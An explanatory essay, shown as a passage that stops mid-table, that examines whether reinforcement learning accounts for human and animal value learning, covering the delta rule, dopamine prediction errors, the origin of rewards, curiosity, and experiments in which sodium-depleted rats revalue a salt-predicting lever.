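# Is Reinforcement Learning a Poor Model of Human Value Learning and Choice?

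## What reinforcement learning assumes about a learner

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of models in which an agent learns from rewards how to gain as much reward as possible over time. Computer scientists use it to train programs that play Go or steer balloons through the stratosphere. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same equations to describe how people and other animals learn. In these models, a learner tries an option, experiences the outcome, revises an estimate of how good the option is, and uses that estimate to choose next time.

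In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argued that this picture leaves the origin of reward unexplained, and that much human choice looks more like closing the distance to a desired state. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that rewards reach the agent from outside, that people learn by updating estimates of value, and that people have a reward function at all, meaning a rule that assigns a reward to each situation, or to each action in a situation. Evidence against one of these claims need not count against the others.

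### The parts of the model

*Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) lists what a formal RL problem contains. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing at a particular junction. An action is something the agent can do there, such as turning left. The transition function gives the state that each action leads to, or the probability of each possible state if the result is uncertain. The reward function gives a number, the reward, which counts as good or bad in itself when the agent learns. The agent behaves according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. If someone turns left at the junction nine days in ten, their policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 in that state.

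The agent's aim is to make the discounted return as large as possible. This is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total. Theorists first introduced discounting to keep the sum finite, according to Niv's *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (2009), but it also fits people's and animals' preference for sooner rewards. Mathematically, it is equivalent to a constant interest rate or a constant chance at each step that the task ends.

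Value is the return the agent can expect from a state or an action, and it often differs from the immediate reward. Queueing for a concert ticket brings no reward, or perhaps a negative one, but it has high value because it leads to the concert. RL explains how queueing comes to seem good, but not why the concert is good, because its equations take the concert's reward as given.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto, who developed many of the field's core methods, place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. They add that an RL agent is not like a whole animal, which would consist of many such agents along with other components. Reward can therefore come from outside the agent but still be computed inside the animal's brain, which leaves room for an animal's enjoyment of food to depend on its own hunger.

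The formalism also assumes a given list of states and actions. Collins and Cockburn point out that people and animals have no such list, so they must work out which situations are worth telling apart before they can attach values to them.

### Correcting an estimate and making a choice

The simplest setting for all this is a bandit task, an experiment in which a person repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) Write Q(a) for the person's current estimate of option a. After each choice of that option, the delta rule revises the estimate:

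Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward received, Q(a) is the reward expected, and the difference between them, r − Q(a), is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to the old estimate. Suppose a player expects 50 points from a machine, receives 80, and has a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 30, a tenth of that is 3, and the new estimate is 53. Another 80 produces an error of 27 and an estimate of 55.7. With a learning rate of 0.7, the first win would have raised the estimate to 71, and one low reward could have lowered it just as quickly. The player doesn't need to remember individual outcomes, because the estimate is a running average that gives recent rewards the most weight.

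Estimates alone do not settle what to do. A player who always took the machine with the highest estimate might never find out that a neglected one was better. Models of human choice therefore usually add some randomness through the softmax rule, which for two options A and B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(A) − Q(B))))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. If the two options have values of 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 0, the player picks each option half the time. With β at 5, the player picks the higher-valued option about 73% of the time, and with β at 20, about 98% of the time.

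To fit the model, a researcher looks for the α and β that make a participant's sequence of choices most probable. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, a meta-analysis on reduced capacity for pleasure, applies models of this type to each participant's choices, trial by trial. This is a more demanding standard than predicting an average.

Many rewards arrive only after several steps, and for these the delta rule needs an extension called temporal-difference learning. The prediction error becomes

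δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

where V is the estimated value of a state. A step that earns nothing can now produce a positive error if it leads somewhere better than expected. Over repeated experience, value spreads backward from the concert to the ticket, and from the ticket to the queue. Niv gives money as the main everyday case: people come to treat it as good because it predicts food, shelter and much else.

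### Stored values and planning

Both update rules above are model-free, meaning that the learner acts on stored estimates and keeps no record of what leads to what. A model-based learner plans, using knowledge of what actions lead to and how rewarding the results are.

Collins and Cockburn illustrate the difference between model-free and model-based learning with a student's choice of lunch. The cafeteria, east of the student's lab, serves passable food worth a reward of 1. The coffee shop to the west has never sold food, so for lunch it is worth 0. One day the student walks east and finds a stand in front of the cafeteria with samples from the coffee shop's new menu, worth 10. A model-free learner stores only one value for going east and one for going west. Going east has just brought a large reward, so the next day the learner goes east again and ends up with the bland cafeteria meal. A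 model-based learner works out that the good food comes from the coffee shop and goes west.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes model-free learning as an elaborated version of Thorndike's Law of Effect, the principle that animals repeat actions that led to reward. Model-free learning takes little computation, but it adapts slowly when the world changes. Planning adapts immediately, but the computation it requires can quickly become prohibitive as the possibilities multiply.

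Researchers devised the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based learning in people. Each first choice usually leads to one second stage and occasionally to another, and a further choice at either stage may earn a reward. The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. After such a trial, a model-free learner tends to repeat the first choice because it was rewarded, while a model-based learner tends to switch because the other first option leads more reliably to the stage where the reward was. The original study found signs of both kinds of learning in human choices.

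Evidence of planning counts against a purely model-free account but not against reward functions, because a planner uses a reward function directly, while a model-free learner only receives its output. As Collins and Cockburn observe, people don't encounter rewards as numbers in the world, so either kind of learner needs some process that turns a slice of apple into a quantity of reward.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the most ambitious claim about what such quantities can do. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the formal conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true. Sutton and Barto are more guarded in their teaching slides, where they ask whether a single reward number is an adequate notion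 of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

The hypothesis is about what rewards can express, not what happens inside a learner. An observer could describe a chess player's goal with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, even if the player never receives or computes that number.

### Why psychologists took it up

Psychologists knew the delta rule long before RL became fashionable. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of conditioning, the process by which an animal learns, for example, that a light predicts food. In their model, the strength of each cue changes in proportion to the gap between what happened and what all the cues present jointly predicted. Niv calls it arguably the most influential model of animal learning to date, and its explanation of blocking shows why. In blocking, animals that already know a light predicts food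 learn little about a tone later presented with it. The model explains this because the light already predicts the food fully, leaving no error to drive learning about the tone.

The Rescorla–Wagner model also predicted an effect nobody had yet observed. Suppose an animal learns separately that the light and the tone each predict the food. If both then appear together with the usual amount of food, the joint prediction is twice what arrives, so both cues should lose strength even though the animal is fed every time. Experimenters later found this effect. But the model could not explain how a cue gains strength by predicting another cue, and it ignored the timing of events within a trial. Temporal-difference learning fixed both problems.

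Engineers had meanwhile derived similar rules from the mathematics of optimal control. This gave psychologists a standard, missing from their own models, for how an animal should behave if its goal is to maximise reward. Niv argues that departures from this standard are also informative, because they may reveal a limit on the animal's computing power or suggest that the animal is maximising something other than what the researcher assumed. But if researchers can change the assumed reward whenever behaviour fails to maximise it, the general claim that animals maximise reward becomes very hard to refute.

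The models did well in the laboratory. In learning tasks, people become more likely to pick an option the more often it has rewarded them. In *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) illustrate this with data from one of their experiments. In bandit tasks, the delta rule and softmax reproduce this gradual shift with as few as two adjustable parameters per person.

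In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from monkeys' dopamine cells, which many researchers then thought signaled reward itself. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. A signal of reward itself should have kept responding to the juice. The cells' behavior instead matched a temporal-difference prediction error, which rises at a surprise, stays at zero for an expected reward, and goes negative when that reward fails to come. Theorists proposed in the mid-1990s that dopamine carries such an error. Researchers dispute how much of dopamine's activity this explains, but the proposal tied RL to the brain more closely than most psychological theories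 have been. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) follows this research through to recent work linking dopamine to "distributional" RL, in which a system learns the whole spread of possible rewards and not just the average.

### What "people are reinforcement learners" can mean

The statement that people are reinforcement learners can be read in three ways, and RL's success on several fronts makes it easy to lose track of which the evidence supports. On a behavioural reading, it means only that RL equations describe and predict people's choices. An algorithmic reading adds that people hold estimates of value in mind and correct them using prediction errors. A neural reading adds that particular brain circuits do this, with dopamine carrying the error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain where the values are supposed to be stored. *Reinforcement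 learning with Marr* (2016) describes RL as what many consider the "poster child" for the vision scientist David Marr's separate levels of explanation, which run from the problem a system solves through its algorithm to its physical machinery. It finds open questions at every level.

Collins and Cockburn note that "reinforcement learning" means different things in different fields. Computer scientists use it for a class of problems and algorithms, psychologists for learning from good and bad outcomes, and neuroscientists for dopamine-dependent changes in brain connections. These meanings overlap but are not equivalent, so people can mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

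The most common mistake is to infer people's learning algorithm from their behaviour. Eckstein and colleagues argue that a good fit shows only that participants could have used the model's algorithm, because infinitely many others would fit equally well. For example, someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss needs to remember only the last trial, but can look much like a delta-rule learner with a high learning rate.

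Eckstein and colleagues describe data from 187 children and adolescents who learned the correct response to each of several pictures. A standard RL model suggested that learning rates do not change with age when it was fitted to blocks with three pictures, but that they rise with age when it was fitted to blocks with five. A model that combined RL with working memory, the small and quickly fading store of recent events, resolved the contradiction. Participants had learned the three-picture blocks mostly through working memory, but the standard RL model treated this learning as value updating.

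Better statistics may not catch such errors. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) fitted common RL models to simulated data, so they knew what had generated the behaviour. Incomplete models could pass many standard checks of fit and still give biased estimates of their parameters.

The parameters are harder to interpret than their names suggest. Eckstein and colleagues call β decision noise, while *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, a study of gambling and cocaine use disorders, calls it reinforcement sensitivity. These are different psychological traits, but if a learner's estimates start at zero, doubling every reward has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling β. Choices alone then cannot distinguish a person who cares more about winning from one who chooses less erratically.

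Average learning rates estimated in similar adult samples range from 0.05 to 0.7, depending on the task and the model. Eckstein and colleagues report that when 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three similar learning tasks, a person's learning rate in one did not predict their rate in the others, as it should have if the learning rate were a fixed property of some mechanism in the head. Decision noise was more consistent across tasks. They conclude that these are models of behaviour and not of cognition, which seems right at least for the learning rate.

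RL algorithms are also hard to map onto the brain. Collins and Cockburn think it likely that the dopamine-dependent process is fairly slow, and that the fast learning people often show in bandit tasks draws on working memory and memory for particular episodes. If so, the delta rule may fit people's choices, and dopamine cells may carry a prediction error, without that error producing the choices. Activity in the brain's "RL network" doesn't guarantee that RL is taking place either, because dopamine is also involved in movement control and mental effort.

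Objections to RL therefore differ in how much of it they challenge. Proof that memory or habit, rather than learned values, drives choices in some tasks would refute the algorithmic reading for those tasks, but the equations could still predict choices. A failure to find stored values in the brain would weaken the neural reading most. Juechems and Summerfield's objection about the origin of reward applies even if the model fits well. In a bandit task, the experimenter decides that points are good and the model treats them as the reward, r, but outside the laboratory no experimenter specifies what counts as reward.

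## The problem of where rewards come from

An engineer who trains a driverless car by RL writes its reward function by hand, perhaps with points for arriving quickly and penalties for breaking traffic laws, but nobody writes one for a fox or a person. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield base an argument they call the "reward paradox" on this difference.

1. An RL agent needs a reward signal, because it corrects its estimates of value by comparing them with the reward it receives.
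2. In artificial intelligence, a person designs the rule that produces this signal.
3. Nature has no such designer, and nothing in a forest or an office scores each action the way a video game awards points for shooting monsters.
4. Animals have no obvious input channel for reward apart from their ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation, just as its colour is.
5. Observations don't arrive with a reward attached, so the agent has to work out for itself how good they are.

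Value, they conclude, "must be inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world".

Juechems and Summerfield point out that appealing to reproductive success leaves open how an animal learns which actions increase it. An evolutionary biologist might say that the number of surviving offspring is a measure of success that the world supplies, but an animal has to decide what to eat long before that number is known.

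The premises show only that something inside the animal turns observations into rewards. That could be a reflex, a calculation or a considered judgement, so "inferred" is too strong a word. Suppose that sugar on the tongue triggered the same burst of activity in every brain because of wiring present at birth. The reward would come from inside the animal rather than from the world, but the animal would not have inferred it.

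### Four assumptions and three cases

Juechems and Summerfield trace the problem to four assumptions that RL inherited from machine learning: that rewards come from the environment, that a dedicated channel delivers them, that the agent can't store or exchange them, and that a single number usually captures them.

All four assumptions hold for a program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man, but even in this case, which suits them best, they don't describe a human player. The game computes the score, the program receives each change in it as a number separate from the picture on the screen, the points have no use later in the game, and there is only one score. A person sees the score as digits on the same screen as the ghosts, and may not care about it. Some people play to reach the next maze, or to let a child win.

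The idea that the environment supplies rewards fits much less well when a committed vegetarian is offered a hamburger. The same hamburger would please a meat eater, so the difference must lie in the diners. Both can see and smell it, but neither has a separate sense that detects how good it is. Whoever eats it stores the energy, which makes a second hamburger less attractive. The vegetarian may also find that the hamburger smells delicious and still feel that eating it is wrong, and it isn't obvious that one number can represent both reactions.

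Money in a bank account comes closest to a single number, but it exists to be stored and exchanged. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) distinguishes rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which the brain produces. In RL, only the signal has to be fleeting. A modeller can treat the bank balance as part of the agent's state and have the reward signal come when the agent spends the money. Until then, the money has value without bringing reward, like the queue for the concert.

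So the mathematics of RL can handle savings, and the objection applies better to how researchers use RL. In a typical gambling experiment, researchers model each payment as the reward and leave out how much the participant has already won. When a monkey working for juice is no longer thirsty enough to continue, the experimenter usually ends the session. Juechems and Summerfield complain that researchers treat such changes in the animal's state as a nuisance, though a theory of motivation ought to explain them.

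### Moving the boundary inside the body

The best reply to the assumptions about origin and channel predates the paradox by a decade. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) called it "seriously misleading" to picture an animal as an RL agent that receives reward from the outside world. They distinguished an external environment, which contains food, weather and other animals, from an internal environment, which contains everything inside the organism except the component that learns from reward. The internal environment includes the critic, a process that turns the current situation into a reward signal. Every reward signal therefore arises inside the animal, and the dedicated channel is a connection between two parts of its nervous system.

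Juechems and Summerfield foresee a version of this reply. They grant that a modeller might count hunger as part of the environment, but they find it much harder to count moods or moral attitudes. Barto had already included memories and beliefs in the internal environment, so they too can influence the reward signal. This sounds odd only if "environment" means the world outside the body. A vegetarian can't make a hamburger appealing by deciding that it is, so the distaste meets Sutton and Barto's test for belonging to the environment.

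The reply works, but if the RL agent is only one component of the person who declines the hamburger, the critic has to account for everything that makes vegetarians differ from meat eaters, and RL has no theory of the critic. Barto accepts that the conventional framework takes the reward signal as given and so leaves out much of what psychologists mean by motivation. He counts the omission as an advantage because the same mathematics applies whatever produces the reward.

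### Evolution as the designer

Natural selection is the obvious explanation for how animals could have a reward function that nobody wrote. On this account, ancestors whose brains treated sugar, water and warmth as good left more descendants, so animals are now born with a rule that links certain sensations to reward and don't have to infer it. Other things become valuable by predicting these primary rewards.

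Juechems and Summerfield accept the account for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue. The hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate the body's internal state, sends signals about these needs to dopamine neurons. *The parabrachial nucleus is a critical link* describes another route, a brainstem relay that carries pain signals to the same neurons. The relay probably carries taste signals too, since destroying it stops tastes from raising dopamine.

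The retina has receptors for light, which is a physical quantity, but no receptor detects the property of being rewarding. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) explains that the brain assigns value to objects according to their usefulness for survival and reproduction, and that researchers can identify rewards only by how animals behave towards them. The review is by Wolfram Schultz, whose laboratory recorded the dopamine responses that first drew neuroscientists to RL. Juechems and Summerfield cite it when they report that some proponents of RL have even called dopamine neurons the "reward retina", but it gives a good reason not to take that comparison literally.

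Dopamine cells are also too sensitive to context to resemble a simple reward detector. They stop responding to juice once a cue predicts it. *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli* (Kobayashi and Schultz, 2014) reports that the cells responded strongly to stimuli that brought no reward if rewards were plentiful in the surrounding context. The responses shrank, and often vanished, as the experimenters separated the stimuli from that context. *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling* (Schultz, 2016) describes a response that begins as a brief reaction to almost any stimulus and only then comes to reflect subjective value. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues, 2020) concludes from experiments with rats that the rewarding effect of electrical brain stimulation does not have to pass through dopamine cells.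 These findings rule out a single sense organ for reward, but not an evolved reward function, which could take context into account and act through several circuits.

Singh and colleagues made the evolutionary reply precise enough to simulate. They keep two scores apart. Fitness, F, rates an agent's whole life from outside, and the agent never observes it. Reward, r, guides the agent's learning while it lives. The optimal reward function is

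r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from r, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The optimal reward function is thus the one whose learners end up fittest, whether or not it resembles fitness itself.

In one simulation, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Only the locations of food and water vary from one life to the next. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

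Agents did very poorly when they got a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, although not being hungry was the only thing that raised their fitness. The best reward function also penalised thirst, giving −0.05 to an agent that was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. Every function that outperformed the best of those that ignored thirst also penalised it, but if relief from thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

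An agent could in principle learn the value of water from food rewards alone, because drinking makes later meals possible and value spreads backward from those meals to drinking. But this learning takes time, and the agent's life is short. A built-in dislike of thirst gives it something to learn from immediately. Barto cites later simulations in which good reward functions likewise compensated for a learner's lack of time or information. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor animals that care about many things besides reproduction, and the best things for them to care about depend partly on how well they learn.

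The simulation also has a designer, since Singh and colleagues chose the fitness function and decided that reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises a related objection, that theories attributing reward to evolution still need a formal account of the evolutionary process. That seems too much to require of a reply to the paradox, because in nature differences in survival and reproduction serve as the fitness function without anyone having to specify them.

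A more serious limit is that selection can only build in what stays constant over many generations. In the simulation, the effect of thirst was the same in every life, so selection built it into the reward function, but the location of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it. Law degrees and pension funds are too recent for evolution to have made them rewarding in themselves. A defender of the evolutionary reply has to say that people value such things because they lead, or once led, to something that evolution made rewarding long ago.

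De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, finds the view unconvincing because it seems to turn science and love into mere means of triggering innate reward signals. If the signal itself is the goal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Animals do something similar. Schultz (2024) writes in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that monkeys and rodents repeat behaviours that excite their dopamine neurons. People, however, can recognise such compulsive behaviour as a trap and resist it.

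The complaint about mere means is the weaker of the two. A model-free learner keeps no record of why it came to value something, so a learned value needn't feel like a means to anything. The objection about the button is harder to answer. De Font-Reaulx proposes treating innate reward signals as evidence about how good things are, rather than as the good itself. Someone who knows about an optical illusion can discount the eye's evidence about how far away an object is, and someone who knows that a button produces the reward signal artificially can discount that signal in the same way. This uses the retina comparison better than the original argument did, but it requires the brain to represent some further quantity that the signals are evidence of.

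### Adding curiosity

Another way to close the gap is to give the agent rewards that don't depend on food, points or money. Psychologists have long known that animals do things for their own sake. Barto describes a 1950 experiment in which rhesus monkeys spent many hours learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle, with no food or water for succeeding. In RL, a programmer can imitate this by adding a term to the reward:

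total reward = task reward + curiosity bonus

The bonus might be the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next, which would attract the agent to surprising places until it has learned about them. Adding this bonus doesn't change the learning rule.

Such a reward can't be a fixed property of the stimulus. In a 1957 experiment that Barto recounts, rats could move between two loops of a runway, one with horizontal stripes and one with vertical stripes, which looked busier because they flickered past as the rats ran. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats rarely switched in the other direction. The walls hadn't changed, so the rats' experience must have changed what they found attractive. This supports Juechems and Summerfield's claim that animals generate reward internally, and Barto's claim that RL can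 accommodate such rewards, provided the critic has access to what the animal has learned.

Curiosity need not be an arbitrary addition either. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues put two boxes on the grid and let food appear in them only halfway through a life of 20,000 steps. The best of some 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when it had just opened a box (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes to no benefit, which an observer would have called play. When the food arrived, they could exploit it at once, while agents with rewards based only on fitness still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

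Juechems and Summerfield reply that in most such work curiosity supplements an external reward rather than replacing it, so the work only partly explains where rewards come from. In 2019 they added that agents driven purely by internal signals had not yet shown complex behaviour in anything like a natural environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some progress towards internal rewards that work across many environments, but also reports that each kind tends to fail in its own way. A reward for surprise, for example, can draw an agent to a television. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) discusses an experiment in which agents controlled a television that gave them a steady source of surprise but didn't help with their task. Some agents still found their way to the task reward.

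In 1959 the psychologist Robert White objected to colleagues who explained play and exploration by adding an "activity drive" or a "manipulation drive" to hunger and thirst. He argued that if theorists could add a drive whenever an animal did something new, the idea of a drive would become unrecognisable. A theorist who adds a reward term for every puzzling behaviour runs the same risk. The box simulation largely avoids it because Singh and colleagues derived the taste for opening boxes from its effect on fitness rather than adding it by hand.

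### Whether the paradox refutes RL

Both sides accept much of the paradox. Singh and Barto agree that all reward signals arise inside the animal, and Schultz agrees that the brain assigns value rather than detecting it. The argument refutes the claim that rewards reach people ready-made from outside, which leading RL theorists had rejected years earlier. It does not affect the delta rule, which works the same way whether r comes from a slot machine or from a vegetarian's conscience. It also does not show that people lack a reward function, because a rule inside the head that turns situations into rewards would be one. Juechems and Summerfield's alternative, in which reward is progress towards a desired state, supplies such a rule.

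The paradox therefore identifies a gap in RL rather than an error. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the standard theory doesn't specify how to define reward for a living being and leaves that decision to the designer of each model. This is harmless for engineers but matters a good deal for psychologists, because without such a definition the claim that people maximise reward is hard to test.

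In laboratory tasks, it is easy to miss when a participant's reward function differs from the one in the model. The participant may only want enough money for the bus home, or may be bored and curious about the other option. The difference may then appear in the fitted model as an unusual learning rate or as noise.

Newton's second law is incomplete in a comparable way. It gives an object's acceleration given the forces on it, and nobody considers it false for leaving out where those forces come from. But physicists also have laws of gravity and electromagnetism, which let them calculate the forces without first watching the object move. Psychologists can do something similar for thirst, because they can measure the body's need for water separately from the animal's choices, but they have nothing nearly as good for the choice of a career.

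## Value that changes with bodily state and with the alternatives on offer

A delta-rule learner keeps one running estimate of value for each option and updates it only after trying that option again. People and animals are more flexible. An animal can come to like a taste it disliked the day before because its body's needs have changed. A person can learn to prefer the worse of two options because the better one was presented alongside something even better. Psychologists often call both effects context sensitivity, but they require different changes to the theory.

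### A lever that predicts salt

Salt is useful for studying bodily need because a laboratory rat on ordinary food has never been short of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a cage where a metal lever slid in as a sound played, and a tube then squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third by nothing.

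After at least 50 of these pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever appeared after the injections, before the rats had tasted the salt again, they went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they kept ignoring the third lever.

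When the squirts of salt solution resumed later that day, the rats responded with the tongue movements they normally made to sugar. Several days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since. Twelve rats is a small sample, but the effect was large and confined to one lever. It also agrees with experiments going back to the 1960s, in which sodium-depleted rats sought out places or flavours they associated with salt.

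A table of stored values can't produce this. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −4 after training, and salt would now be worth +4. Before the first taste, the estimate is still −4, so the rat should keep away. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises above zero only after the seventh pleasant taste.

Adding the rat's bodily state to the table does not help either, because "salt lever while short of sodium" would be a new entry with no learned value. To behave as they do, the rats must have some way of working out the lever's value in that state before they have experienced it.

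### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists more often run this kind of test by lowering the value of a reward. In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal learns to work for a food, or learns that a cue predicts it. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and measures whether the animal still responds when no food arrives. An animal acting on stored values should respond as much as before, while an animal that has that particular food in mind should respond less.

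Whether animals respond immediately when a food loses its appeal depends on their training. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) reports that cues paired directly with a food tend to lose their appeal as soon as the food does. Cues that only predict other cues are less affected, and after long training animals can keep seeking a food that has been devalued. Many researchers take this persistence as a sign of model-free control.

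Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, which they call defocusing. With long training, the animal's representation of the food may blur from "watermelon" into "something juicy and pleasant". The animal may then keep seeking the food even after watermelon has made it ill, because the blurred representation no longer identifies the food as watermelon. Such an animal would still be predicting an outcome, so persistence after devaluation is weaker evidence for stored values than it appears.

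Some animals do seem unable to revalue an outcome until they have tasted it in their new bodily state. In a 1952 experiment that Dayan and Berridge describe, thirsty rats learned where to find water in a maze that also contained food. When the rats were later hungry instead, they kept going to the water and ignored the food until they had eaten some while hungry. Robinson and Berridge cite similar failures in sodium-depleted rats, which did not act to get salt until they had tasted it again.

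Those rats had to choose an action based on its outcome, whereas the rats in the lever experiment only had to react to a cue. Dayan and Berridge describe one way to reconcile the results. A planning system may estimate the new value of an outcome, but the estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is unfamiliar. Habit then controls behaviour until the rat tastes the outcome, which removes the uncertainty. A prediction from a cue is less uncertain, since it doesn't depend on whether an action will work. This account is plausible, but it explains the difference after the fact.

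As Juechems and Summerfield complain, researchers have used devaluation experiments mainly to study how animals learn what leads to what, and have said little about how the food itself loses its value.

### Incentive salience and its translation into RL

Incentive salience theory is about that missing step. It distinguishes how much an animal "likes" a reward when it gets it from how much it "wants" the reward beforehand, and neither has to be conscious. According to the theory, how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on what the animal has learned about the cue and on the state of the animal's brain and body when it meets the cue again.

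The theory grew out of work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces one of the theory's ideas to alliesthesia, the way bodily need changes pleasure. For example, warmth is pleasant to someone who is cold, and even seawater tastes good to an animal short of sodium. Toates proposed that need changes the appeal of learned cues in the same way.

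Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into an equation. In the version for salt, the motivational value of a cue is

learned reward + log κ + γV(next state)

where κ stands for the animal's current state. If κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the cue keeps its learned value. If the learned reward is −2 and nothing follows it, a κ of 55 adds about 4 and makes the cue attractive, with a value of +2. Simply multiplying the learned reward by κ would not work, because a positive multiplier can make a bad thing worse but can't make it good.

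The equation describes the reversal but does not explain how the rat produces it. If κ rose for every cue, the sugar lever should have become more attractive too. The change must be limited to the lever that predicts salt, so the rat must have learned which taste follows which lever, as well as how unpleasant the taste was. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the rats were using a model of the world. Berridge helped devise the equation, and he and Dayan accept that a full account of the computation is still missing.

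Their reply can be put in the terms of ordinary RL. Let o be an outcome, such as a salty taste, and b the state of the body. The value of a cue is then

V(cue, b) = the sum over outcomes of P(o | cue) × r(o, b)

During training, the rat learns that P(salt | lever) is close to 1, and it does not need to relearn this after the injections. The injections change only the bodily state, b, so r(salt, b) goes from negative to positive and the salt lever's value changes with it. The sugar lever keeps its value because sodium depletion does not change r(sugar, b).

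This is one-step planning, but it differs from planning as RL researchers usually describe it. An ordinary planner values an outcome by how good it was on earlier occasions. These rats had only bad memories of salt, so the value they placed on it when salt-depleted had to come from something other than their experience.

The rule that salt is good when the body lacks it most likely comes from evolution, since wild animals do run short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge cite a finding that rats could still revalue what they had learned about salt after surgical removal of the neocortex, which suggests that the machinery is fairly old and basic. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) likewise makes the usefulness of salt depend on the animal's physiological state, including a state it has never been in. Homeostatic models go further and derive such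 a rule from the distance between the body's present and desired condition.

The results are harder to fit to the neural account of RL, in which dopamine carries the error that trains stored values. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that encountering the salt lever while short of sodium raised levels of a protein that marks recent neural activity. The increase appeared in the region that contains dopamine cells and in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum to which those cells project. Dayan and Berridge infer that dopamine may reflect model-based evaluation as well as stored values. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The two findings could both be right if wanting salt and being drawn to a lever that predicts it depend on different circuits,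 but dopamine's role here remains unsettled.

### When the alternatives set the scale

Value also changes with the alternatives on offer, because people tend to judge an outcome by comparing it with the others available. This effect appears in people earning points on a computer, so the body's needs can't explain it.

Range adaptation is the best-known account. It says that the learner rescales each reward by its place between the worst and best outcomes in the same context:

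rescaled reward = (r − worst) / (best − worst)

The worst outcome therefore counts as 0 and the best as 1, whether the best is a penny or a thousand pounds. The learner then applies the delta rule to the rescaled reward.

Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues tested whether the value people learn for an option depends on the alternatives on offer. Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe and reanalyse their experiment in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. Participants learned about symbols in fixed pairs, where one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win gave 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others, and a symbol that did not win gave nothing.

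| Symbol | Learned alongside | Prize and chance of winning | Average points | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 points, 75% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | A | 10 points, 25% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | D | 1 point, 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
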